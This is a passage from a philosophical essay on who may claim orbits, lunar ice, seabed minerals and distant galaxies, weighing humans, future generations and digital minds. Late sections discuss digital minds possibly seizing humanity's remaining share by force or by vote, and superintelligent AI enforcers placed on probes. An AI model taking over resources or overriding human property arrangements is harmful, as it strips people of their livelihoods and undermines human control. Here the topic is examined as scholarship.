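Legally, SpaceX has not taken any orbit from anyone. It says it never claimed exclusive access to particular orbits or priority over future systems. The rocket company Blue Origin asked the FCC to state on SpaceX's licence that the licence conveys no such right, and SpaceX objected only to having this "truism" on its licence and nobody else's. The licence also requires SpaceX to coordinate its use of radio frequencies with future operators. The arrangement is close to the rule of capture for groundwater, under which anyone may pump from an aquifer that nobody owns.

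A satellite still keeps others out of the space it occupies, so it matters how much room is left. SpaceX says that its system would fill only 0.005% of the volume between 500 and 2,000 kilometres. It calculated this by adding up the volume of imaginary tubes, each one kilometre wide, drawn around the orbital paths. Its example layout has 1,544 paths, and the figure does not depend on how many satellites each path contains. Counting the full altitude bands that the satellites would occupy, 686 to 744 kilometres and 946 to 1,002, gives a share of about 7%. The smaller figure is reasonable if every operator always knows where every satellite is and can steer around it, but the larger one is closer to what a cautious newcomer would avoid.

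Volume also matters less than sunlight. In the example layout, half of the satellites share 44 sun-synchronous paths. Some of these paths hold 11,131 satellites each, about 4 kilometres apart, so one passes any given point on the path every half second. A rival could use a neighbouring path, but nine companies on a list kept by the Secure World Foundation, a space policy organisation, are already planning orbital data centres. According to *SpaceX “Starmind” Constellation* (David, 2026), the FCC is still reviewing other applications. The wait before someone else would have used these orbits may be much shorter than the villagers' 20 years.

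Amazon Leo (2026), Amazon's satellite network, petitioned the FCC to deny the application. It said that launching a million satellites would take centuries and called the application "a speculative placeholder" (quoted in Forrester, 2026, *Amazon Leo urges FCC to block Musk’s 1m satellite plan*). The FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, replied that Amazon should worry about its own launches. Via Satellite (2026) reported that Amazon Leo had 212 satellites in orbit out of a planned 3,232, half of which were due by July.

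Amazon could be right both that nobody will build SpaceX's system and that the system would shut out competitors, though SpaceX thinks these arguments contradict each other. Investors may hesitate to fund a rival constellation when someone else has permission to put a million satellites in the same region, even if those satellites never fly. SpaceX does not have to launch the first one until 2033. A claim can keep others out of orbits that stay empty, which is the worst outcome for them because they can't use the orbits and nothing useful is happening there.

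Hainaut's results suggest that low orbits may be scarcer than the volume figures imply. He concludes that, to avoid serious losses to astronomy, no more than about 100,000 satellites should orbit the Earth, all of them too faint to see. Starmind alone would have ten times that many. If governments adopted the limit and divided it equally among the 193 members of the United Nations, each could have about 518 satellites. SpaceX already has about twenty times as many. After the approval, ESO made the broader complaint that the project would "fundamentally alter the night sky for everyone on the planet", including people in countries that had no say in the decision.

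### Owning the ice but not the Moon

An orbit can be reused once a satellite leaves it, but taking lunar ice or asteroid metal leaves less for others. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 covers both kinds of resource. Under Article I, the exploration and use of space are "the province of all mankind" and open to all states. Under Article II, no state may appropriate the Moon or any other celestial body by claiming sovereignty, "by means of use or occupation, or by any other means". A state therefore can't acquire lunar ground by Locke's method of working it. Most lawyers think the ban covers companies too, because states are responsible under the treaty for what their companies do in space.

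They disagree about whether a company that digs up ice may own it. Supporters compare the company to a fishing crew, which owns the fish it catches on the high seas but not the sea. Locke made the same distinction between a hunter's deer and the forest. But deer and fish breed, while ice in a lunar crater may have taken billions of years to collect. The distinction fails for a small asteroid, because a company could mine the whole thing without claiming to own it and leave nothing for anyone else.

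A 2015 US law lets American citizens own and sell the space resources they obtain, although the country claims no sovereignty over any celestial body. Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan later passed similar laws. In 2020 the United States and seven other countries signed the Artemis Accords, a set of non-binding principles that more than 60 countries have now joined. The signatories agree that extracting resources is not in itself national appropriation. They also plan to announce "safety zones", which are supposed to be temporary, around their operations and to consult each other before entering one.

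Where good sites are rare, a safety zone could work much like ownership. Near the Moon's poles, a few ridges get sunlight almost all the time. Martin Elvis, Tony Milligan and Alanna Krolikowski pointed out in 2016 that together these ridges cover only about one square kilometre. They imagined a team putting a solar telescope on one ridge and asking others to keep away because visitors would disturb the observations. The team would have the ridge to itself for as long as the telescope worked, without claiming to own it. The operator of a data centre that needed constant power could make the same request.

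Article 11 of the 1979 Moon Agreement instead makes the Moon's natural resources "the common heritage of mankind", and no state, company or person may own them while they are in the ground. The parties promise to set up an international regime when mining is about to become feasible, and to share the benefits fairly, with special consideration for developing countries and countries that helped explore the Moon. Fewer than 20 countries have joined, and none of them has landed a spacecraft on the Moon.

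A United Nations working group is trying to find principles that both camps can accept. Its chair circulated a first draft in 2025, and the group is due to finish in 2027. The principles will be recommendations, so for now no international body would have the power to demand a share from a company that mines the Moon under American law.

### The seabed

The same dispute is further along for deep-sea minerals. Parts of the Pacific floor are covered with potato-sized nodules containing nickel, cobalt and manganese. In 1970 the UN General Assembly declared the seabed beyond national waters the common heritage of mankind. No country voted against, and the United States voted in favour. The 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea, which about 170 parties have joined, put the principle into practice. It gives all rights in the minerals to mankind as a whole, and the International Seabed Authority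 acts on mankind's behalf.

The convention divides mining areas the way parents divide cake. A mining company must propose an area large enough for two mines and split it into two parts of equal estimated value. The Authority then chooses one part to reserve for developing countries or its own mining enterprise, and the company gets the other. If the trustee had to divide the plain this way, the villagers would get 50 units, 10 more than they would ever have used. They could rent out land until they needed it, and the trustee would have no reason to divide the plain unfairly.

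The United States never joined the convention. Its own 1980 seabed mining law treats mining as one of the freedoms of the high seas and, like the 2015 space law, disclaims any sovereignty over the mining site. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits under that seabed law. Five days later a subsidiary of The Metals Company, which already held exploration contracts from the Authority through Nauru and Tonga, applied to the United States for permission to mine. The Authority had not yet agreed on rules for commercial mining, and its secretary-general objected that no country could lawfully bypass the international system. In January 2026 the American ocean agency, NOAA, adopted a rule that lets companies apply for exploration and mining rights together.

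The United States argues that a treaty it never joined cannot limit its freedom to mine. Many other governments reply that the common heritage principle binds everyone, partly because so many countries have long accepted it. If they are right, American permits would let a company take something that belongs to all of them.

### What co-owners can complain about

That charge can hold even if no one is worse off. Suppose four siblings own a holiday cottage together. While three are abroad, the fourth rents it to strangers for a week, keeps the money and leaves the place spotless. The others have lost nothing they would otherwise have had. But they co-owned the cottage, so the fourth needed their agreement and owes them part of the rent. If it had been an unowned hut in the woods, they would have had no complaint.

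Joint ownership of the plain matters most for the 60 units of power that the villagers would never have drawn. Even on the strict reading of Nozick's proviso, which requires compensation only for losses, the trustee may keep those units and pay nothing. But if the villagers jointly own the plain, the trustee wrongs them by taking the units without permission. They could refuse permission or charge for it, even though they would never have used the power.

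In a sequel to his paper on Nozick, Cohen explored how joint ownership affects bargaining between Able, who can farm, and Infirm, who can't. If the land is unowned, Able can take it and leave Infirm to starve, but if they own it jointly, Able needs Infirm's agreement to plough any of it, so Infirm can insist on a share of the crop. Cohen also saw the drawback that Able can hardly do anything without Infirm's permission, even though Able is supposed to own himself. Similarly, if using the plain required everyone's consent, one villager could stop the others from drawing the power they already use.

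Real co-owners avoid this by voting or appointing a manager. The Seabed Authority decides through a council of 36 countries and does not need everyone's agreement. Removing the individual veto also weakens the protection, since the majority can agree to terms that leave a minority with very little.

It is also hard to explain how a group comes to own something it has never touched. Governments made the seabed common heritage by declaring it so. Someone who doubts that a company can claim an asteroid by announcement might also doubt that governments can claim the ocean floor that way on behalf of a larger group. Governments can reply that their declaration left nobody out, which was true when humans were the only candidates. But if digital minds have interests that matter morally, a rule that reserves space for "mankind" excludes them, and they could object to it as the equatorial countries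 objected to other countries' satellites filling the geostationary ring.

### Equal shares

Hillel Steiner and Michael Otsuka think people may appropriate unowned things without asking anyone, provided they take no more than an equal share. In *An Essay on Rights* (1994), Steiner argues that everyone is entitled to an equal share of the value of natural resources. People who hold more than that would pay the difference into a fund, and people who hold less would draw on it. In *Libertarianism without Inequality* (2003), Otsuka requires appropriators to leave everyone else able to acquire an equally good share. He judges a share by the opportunity for well-being it gives its owner, so someone with a disability may need a larger one.

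Suppose that 100 people live in the village and the trustee represents 900 digital minds. An equal share per head gives the villagers 10 units and the minds 90, as in version B. A supporter of equal shares could then defend version B without compensating the villagers for the 30 units they lose from year 20. If there are 9,900 minds, the villagers' share is 1 unit, and they would have to give up nine-tenths of the power they already use.

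Under Steiner's scheme, the villagers could keep using it, but they would owe rent for the other 9 units. The rent would depend on what others would pay for the power, and super-beneficiaries could afford to pay a lot. The villagers might therefore fall deep into debt without changing how they live.

Under Otsuka's measure, if a mind can live as well as a human on 1/120 of the power, it needs only 1/120 of a human's share to have the same opportunity for well-being. With *n* minds, the villagers together would get 100 × 100/(100 + *n*/120) units, instead of 100 × 100/(100 + *n*).

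| Digital minds | Villagers' units, equal share per head | Villagers' units, equal opportunity for well-being |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 40 | 98.8 |
| 900 | 10 | 93.0 |
| 9,900 | 1 | 54.8 |
| 108,000 | 0.1 | 10 |

This approach turns the super-beneficiaries' main argument for getting more, their efficiency, into a reason to give them less. A utilitarian would find this perverse, but it fits the common view that someone who needs less to live well has a weaker claim to more. The approach delays the head-count problem but doesn't solve it, because the villagers still fall below their present 10 units once there are more than 108,000 minds.

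(Steiner and Otsuka are concerned with shares of all natural resources together, so a real calculation would count whatever each side already had elsewhere. If the minds had come from a sunlit plain of their own, they might be entitled to none of this one.)

### Creating new claimants

Under equal shares per head, copying the minds to increase their number from 900 to 9,900 raises their total only from 90 units to 99 and cuts each mind's share from 0.1 units to 0.01. A mind that cared only about its own supply would therefore oppose the copying as strongly as the villagers would. The danger comes from a trustee who wants to maximise the total amount of digital life, or from minds that pool their power and don't care which copy uses it.

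One possible reply is to fix each group's share on a certain date, as with the Sun's output. But if everyone knows the date in advance, the trustee will make the copies the day before. The date would have to be in the past, perhaps before the trustee had heard of the plain, so minds created honestly after that date would get nothing.

Eric Rakowski, in *Equal Justice* (1991), argues that people who choose to have children should provide for them out of their own shares, because it is unfair for that choice to reduce other people's shares. This rule removes digital minds' incentive to copy themselves at the villagers' expense. If the 900 minds became 9,900, the new ones would have to live on the group's 90 units, at about 0.009 units each. That is still about eleven times what a digital mind would need to live as well as a villager does now on 0.1 units. The group could grow to 108,000 minds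 before falling below that standard.

The same rule should then apply to the villagers. If they had enough children to double their number by year 20, those children would have to share the village's 10 units. This seems hard on the children, who did not choose to be born into a large family, and equally hard on a mind that did not choose to be the ten-thousandth copy. Rakowski's rule protects outsiders from losing resources because of someone else's decision, but it does so by giving less to the newcomer, who had even less say in that decision.

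Another way to protect the villagers is to let them keep the 10 units they already draw and divide the other 90 equally among everyone, including them. With 9,900 minds the villagers would have 10.9 units in total, and their total could not fall below 10 however many copies were made. This combines an equal share with Waldron's respect for existing arrangements, but it protects almost none of the 30 units they would have used later. It also gives the first arrivals an advantage that a strict egalitarian would want to justify.

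In 1988, ITU members reserved a geostationary position for each country regardless of population, so Tonga's reservation does not shrink when India's population grows. If the plain were divided by group in the same way, the villagers would get 50 units and the minds 50, however many there were of each. But a group could then gain by splitting in two, and giving 100 villagers as much as 9,900 minds is hard to defend if every mind's interests matter equally.

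Limits on creating new minds address the problem more directly. A trustee might need permission for every copy and have to show that a secure power supply was ready for it. Similar limits on human births would be an outrage, mainly because enforcing them means controlling people's bodies. Limiting copies need not involve that, though it would still restrict something digital minds might care about as much as humans care about having children. The case for a limit is largely that a digital population could double in an afternoon, while a human one takes decades, which gives everyone time to find more power.

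No limit will be perfectly enforced, and a mind created in breach of it would still need power to survive. Its creator ought to provide that power. If the creator has none left, the villagers would face a newcomer that urgently needs power and isn't responsible for the breach. They could give it enough to live on, and charge its creator for it, without accepting that the newcomer has a right to an equal share of the plain.

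## Distant galaxies and people not yet born

A probe that left today at almost the speed of light would take about 2.5 million years to reach the Andromeda galaxy, so nobody uses the galaxy now except to look at it. If the trustee declared that Andromeda belongs to the digital minds, everyone on Earth would have as much as before, and the people who might eventually lose by the claim probably don't exist yet.

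Announcing a claim does not seem enough to establish ownership. Nozick asked whether an astronaut who clears a patch of Mars comes to own the patch, the planet or the whole uninhabited universe, and Locke's theory gives no clear answer. But the trustee could send a probe with machines that build more machines from whatever they find. Once those machines control the galaxy, whether the claim was valid may matter little in practice.

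### Why the first claim might last

On Earth, owners eventually lose what they hold because they die, make mistakes, or face enemies with new weapons. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, by the philosopher William MacAskill, argues that these causes could fade. Owners might live indefinitely, and a civilisation that had already invented almost everything would meet few surprises. Star systems might also be much easier to defend than to conquer. If so, whoever held a star at the start could keep it for as long as they liked, and any later trade would begin from that first distribution.

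MacAskill considers three ways the first distribution might happen. "Finders keepers" favours whoever is most powerful when settlement begins, and an auction favours whoever is richest. A principled procedure could be fairer, but it would make its designers' mistakes permanent. The decision may come sooner than people expect, because sending small, fast probes to every star in the Milky Way and every reachable galaxy would probably use only minutes or hours of the Sun's energy output.

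A short head start could decide the outcome. If two groups both double their industry every year, one that starts five years earlier stays 2⁵ = 32 times as large while that growth continues. The smaller group could get much less than its proportional share of the galaxies, which would be one thirty-third. *Space races settling the universe fast*, a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, concludes that when two groups of the same species race and can see each other's actions, the one with more resources completely pre-empts its rival.

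### What waiting loses

The obvious way to prevent such a race is to make everyone wait. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) calculated how many lives a delay might forgo. The Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy, has about 10¹³ stars. He estimated that each could power 10⁴² computer operations a second, and that a human brain performs at most about 10¹⁷. Each star could then support 10²⁵ humanlike minds, and the supercluster 10³⁸. If each mind lived for about a century, every century of delay would forgo 10³⁸ lives, or roughly 10²⁹ a second. With 10 billion biological humans around each star instead, the loss would be a little over 10¹³ lives a second. By these figures, the same stars could support about 10¹⁵ times as many digital lives as biological ones, far more than the ratio of 120 on the plain.

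Part of the loss comes from stars burning with nobody there to use their light, and part comes from the expansion of the universe. Because the expansion is accelerating, a probe leaving now at nearly the speed of light can only reach galaxies currently within about 16.5 billion light-years, and this limit shrinks by about one light-year for every year of delay. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so each year a fraction of the reachable volume equal to 3/(16.5 billion), or one part in 5.5 billion, passes permanently out of reach. If the reachable region contains 20 billion galaxies, we lose three or four a year.

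That is a lot of galaxies but a tiny share of the total. Waiting a century would lose about one part in 55 million. Bostrom concluded that utilitarians should care far more about safety than speed, since reducing the risk of never settling space by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. The same reasoning supports taking time to negotiate a fair division. If a century of negotiation reduced the chance of a disastrous settlement by even one in a million, it would save more than it lost.

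People who care mainly about those already alive have more reason to hurry. Bostrom pointed out that they would have to weigh the risk of catastrophe against the certainty that people will keep dying of old age while they wait.

### Whether people who don't exist yet can lose anything

Suppose the trustee's machines are the first to reach a nearer target, a star cluster that humans would otherwise have settled a thousand years from now. Mira, who is thirty in the year 3026, wants to live there and finds it closed. She seems to have lost something, as the villagers do in year 20.

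But without the trustee's claim, Mira would probably never have existed. Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In one of his examples, a community decides to use up its resources quickly, which raises living standards for two centuries and then lowers them for a long time. The decision also affects who marries whom and when they conceive their children. After a few generations, no one alive would have existed under a policy of conservation. If their lives are worth living, the decision to use up the resources has not made any of them worse off.

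News of the trustee's claim would change people's careers, investments and travel, and therefore which children they had. Shulman and Bostrom similarly note that if we have duties only to particular people, we may have no duty to avoid creating super-beneficiaries when the humans who lose out belong to a later generation and our choice affects who is born into it.

The counterfactual account of harm therefore implies that whether the claim harms Mira depends on how publicly the trustee launched the probe, which is hard to believe. If the launch was so discreet that it affected nobody's relationships, Mira would exist either way, and the claim would harm her. If the trustee held a press conference, she would owe her existence to it, and the claim would not harm her.

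The non-identity problem also concerns only the original claim, whereas Mira is complaining that she can't enter the cluster now. She already exists and would be better off if the machines let her in. The trustee might reply that the claim was valid because it made nobody worse off, so turning her away only fails to benefit her. But on Nozick's view, a title that was sound at first can weaken later. The non-identity problem is therefore a better defence for a trustee who has already used up the stars than for one who is still guarding them.

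### Three possible answers

One answer is that we can wrong only people who already exist. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote that morality is about "making people happy, not making happy people". Steiner reaches a similar conclusion about rights. He thinks rights protect choices, and that people who don't exist yet have no choices for us to respect.

On this view the trustee owes Mira nothing at the time of the claim. But Shulman and Bostrom observe that a strict version of the view would also give us no moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations, and most people reject that. Even on this view, the claim could harm people alive today, because some of them might live long enough to use distant resources. In 2003 Bostrom thought it would be overconfident to put the chance of the necessary breakthroughs below about 1%. A permanent claim would take away whatever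 chance living people have, much as version B takes away the villagers' chance of expanding early.

Another answer is that future people are owed a fair share. Clark Wolf argued in *Contemporary Property Rights, Lockean Provisos, and the Interests of Future Generations* (1995) that the Lockean proviso also protects later generations and limits what present owners may do. Someone can have such a duty without knowing who will benefit. For example, if the law requires a hotel to keep a room suitable for wheelchair users, the hotel owes that room to any guest who needs it.

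Mira doesn't give up her share by being glad to exist, though someone might object that she should be grateful for the claim because she wouldn't exist without it. Similarly, a man whose parents met in a prison camp can be glad to be alive and still demand the house that the guards took from his family.

The size of the share is harder to determine. Dividing the galaxies equally among everyone who will ever live could leave each person almost nothing, and the number of people depends on what earlier generations do. Otsuka avoids this by requiring each generation to ensure that, when its members die, resources at least as valuable as those it acquired become unowned again. Each generation then gets a turn, and no one has to count the later ones. This works better for starlight than for dismantled stars and, like Nozick's limit on bequests, would need a fixed term for owners who never die.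 Thomas Jefferson proposed a fixed term for laws. In a letter quoted in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, he argued that the earth "belongs always to the living generation" and that every law naturally expires after 19 years.

A third answer is that humanity holds the claim as a group. Humanity will still exist in 3026 even though its members will all be different people, so it can be worse off than it would have been without the trustee. The Outer Space Treaty's reference to "all mankind" offers some support for this answer.

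But it is unclear why a loss to the group should matter if no member loses anything. If humans decided to remain a small, contented population on Earth, no human would care that the trustee had left humanity with fewer galaxies. Somebody would also have to act for the group, and today's governments might sell Mira's share and spend the money. The second answer avoids both problems because the share belongs to the people who will need it. It could also include digital minds, which a claim held by humanity leaves out.

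### One ten-thousandth for humans

Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies. The first gives everything to humans, the second gives everything to super-beneficiaries, and the third gives super-beneficiaries 99.99% and humans 0.01%. To someone who cares only about total well-being, the third is about 99.99% as good as the second. They suggest that from an ordinary human point of view it may be more than 90% as good as the first, because digital minds would make total wealth so large. They therefore favour making the third policy more likely and the other two less likely.

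The human share would be enormous by present standards. Even 0.01% of the Sun's output is about 2 billion times humanity's current energy use. The same fraction of the Virgo Supercluster would be a billion stars, or one for every eight people now alive. If those stars were used for digital minds instead, they could support 10³⁴ lives a century by Bostrom's figures. A utilitarian might be reluctant to give up that many lives, even though they are a ten-thousandth of the total.

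Whether humans would find the compromise 90% as good depends on how quickly extra resources stop mattering to them. Suppose today's energy use has a value of zero and each tenfold increase adds the same amount of value. The Sun's whole output is about 13.3 tenfold steps above today's use, and 0.01% of it is 9.3 steps above, which is 70% as good. If we divide the supercluster instead, the figures are 26.3 and 22.3 steps, or 85%. In either case, the compromise would be more than 90% as good only if the benefits levelled off faster, which is plausible for houses and holidays.

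It is less plausible for length of life. The LessWrong post *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* criticises a scenario in which people receive tradable claims to space and some buy up other people's galaxies. The post argues that energy ultimately determines how long someone can exist, so a person with one galaxy would die roughly a thousand times sooner than a person with a thousand. If humans want the stars only for extra years of life, and each extra year is as valuable as the last, a 0.01% share is only 0.01% as good as having everything.

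The tests from the earlier cases also give different verdicts on the compromise.

| Test | Does 0.01% for humans pass? |
|---|---|
| Enough to live on independently | Yes, if nobody can cut off the supply |
| Lenient baseline: no private property anywhere | Almost certainly |
| Strict baseline: the resources stay unclaimed | Only until humans would have used more |
| Equal share per head | Only with at least 9,999 digital minds per human |
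| Equal opportunity for well-being | Only with at least 1.2 million digital minds per human, if each needs 1/120 of a human's resources |

For the Sun alone, the compromise would start to fail the strict baseline in about 1,080 years if human energy use grew by 2% a year. Without the digital minds, humans could have kept increasing their energy use for about another 465 years before using the Sun's entire output. The minds might compensate them with technology that humans would never have developed alone, which would satisfy the strict baseline if it made up the whole loss. If everyone were entitled to an equal share, the digital minds could be the ones with a complaint. With a million digital minds for every human, humans would be getting about a hundred times their share.

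The location of the human share matters too. A ten-thousandth that included the Sun and its neighbours would leave people everything they use now, but one made up of galaxies a billion light-years away would be almost worthless to anyone alive.

### Whether the division would hold

Shulman and Bostrom think describing a good division of resources is easier than maintaining it. Once the digital minds held nearly all the resources, they could take the rest. They might not need force, since they would be a huge majority and could vote to change the property system. It would help if star systems were defensible, but the human systems might have to withstand neighbours with 9,999 times their resources.

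Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of digital minds that live well and want to preserve the arrangement. They compare this with the common view that a society may protect minorities who are expensive to support. But they ask whether it is acceptable to design minds to consent. Parents teach their children to respect existing institutions, but most people would be much more uneasy about engineering the children's genes to ensure that respect.

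Others doubt that any such division would last. *On Owning Galaxies* argues that people who expect to trade company shares for galaxies fail to imagine how much superintelligent AI would change, and so wrongly assume that property rights will survive it. If so, a human title to 0.01% would protect humans only as far as the digital minds were willing to respect it. It would still matter whether they ought to respect it, especially if their designers had any influence over what they cared about.

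### Settling shares before anyone can reach them

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), by Fin Moorhouse, argues that some good deals are possible only while we don't know how things will turn out, just as you can insure a house against lightning only before it strikes. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do nearly everything people can.) This argument counts against the common view that we should wait to divide space until we know more.

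In Moorhouse's example, the United States and China each control 10 units of resources. Each has an even chance of ending up with 10,000 units while the other falls to 1. If both value every tenfold increase equally, each values the gamble the same as a guaranteed 100 units, so both would much rather agree to take 5,000 each. Once one side has clearly pulled ahead, it no longer has a reason to agree.

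The philosopher John Rawls used ignorance in a similar way in 1971, when he proposed that people choose fair rules from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing how the rules will affect them. RAND's *Outer Space and the Veil of Ignorance* (2022) suggests this approach for space regulation. But the two governments in Moorhouse's example are ignorant only about which of them will win, so they could divide the galaxies evenly between themselves and leave nothing for other countries, digital minds or Mira. Rawls's veil would protect those left out only if the negotiators also had to imagine that they might be among them.

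Moorhouse mainly worries that people will agree to terms before they are wise enough to judge them. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the nation's wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and sold their vouchers almost at once for very little, and a few insiders ended up with most of the wealth. The same could happen with equal "star credits". Moorhouse suggests capping what anyone can trade away early, perhaps at 10% of their eventual claim, and letting a later arbiter cancel deals that were clearly foolish when people made them. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue* goes further and proposes banning all transfers of the resources that determine how long someone lives. A ban would prevent some trades that benefit both sides, but it would also keep a desperate generation from selling resources the next generation will need.

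Enforcement is also a problem. A reader of Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* objected that powerful parties have often broken their promises once they no longer needed the other side. Moorhouse discusses several remedies, including having both sides grow at the same pace so that neither can get far ahead, and jointly building an AI-controlled force to uphold the agreement. He thinks deals between major powers are the most promising kind but also the hardest to achieve.

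MacAskill puts more emphasis on delay. *How to Make the Future Better* suggests that new space laws should require international agreement before anyone travels beyond the solar system or claims anything there. Legislators might easily accept such a clause now, while it seems to affect nobody. MacAskill also wants major commitments to expire unless people renew them. Intelsat, the first global communications satellite network, began this way, under interim agreements that helped persuade other countries to join the United States. Negotiations for permanent agreements started after five years.

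80,000 Hours' *Space governance* warns that a serious delay may require more international agreement than is achievable, and suggests that deciding early how to allocate property and settle disputes is more promising. Temporary allocations would combine the two approaches, but Moorhouse points out that if one side has become much stronger by the time the terms expire, it can demand a better deal, and both sides may race to gain that advantage. Future people are in the worst position because they can't take part in the first negotiation or the later one. A permanent reserve for latecomers, with temporary terms for everything else, would protect them better than making the whole settlement temporary.

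*Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue* proposes something close to this. People would allocate everything within 1,000 light-years now, and each further shell of 1,000 light-years in a later round. If stars were spread evenly, the second and third rounds would cover seven and nineteen times as many stars as the first, so the first round would leave almost everything unallocated. One commenter objected that people could win later rounds by cloning themselves, and the post's author suggested counting all of someone's clones as a single claimant.

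Distance also makes later rounds of allocation difficult. A probe that leaves today at nearly the speed of light will reach the far edge of the second shell in about 2,000 years. If people on Earth allocate that shell a thousand years from now, news of the decision will arrive a thousand years after the probe. Later rounds can work only if probes stay at home until each decision is made, or carry something that makes them wait when they arrive.

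Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* proposes that every probe leaving the solar system carry a superintelligent AI system that enforces a short list of rules and always remains stronger than the colony around it. The system would stop colonists from seizing other people's stars, destroying the universe or creating suffering on a vast scale, and would otherwise let them govern themselves. It would also limit wasteful racing, in which settlers burn up whole stars to get their probes to the next ones slightly sooner. Punishing offenders afterwards wouldn't work, because a neighbouring galaxy might not hear of a crime for millions of years.

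Forethought acknowledges that the proposal has serious drawbacks. A badly chosen rule could last forever, and a fault shared by every nightwatchman would endanger every colony at once. Voters at home could send amendments, but as the universe expands, the most distant settlements will eventually stop receiving them. A rule that reserves a share for people like Mira, or ends the trustee's title after a certain time, would therefore have to be on board when the probe leaves.
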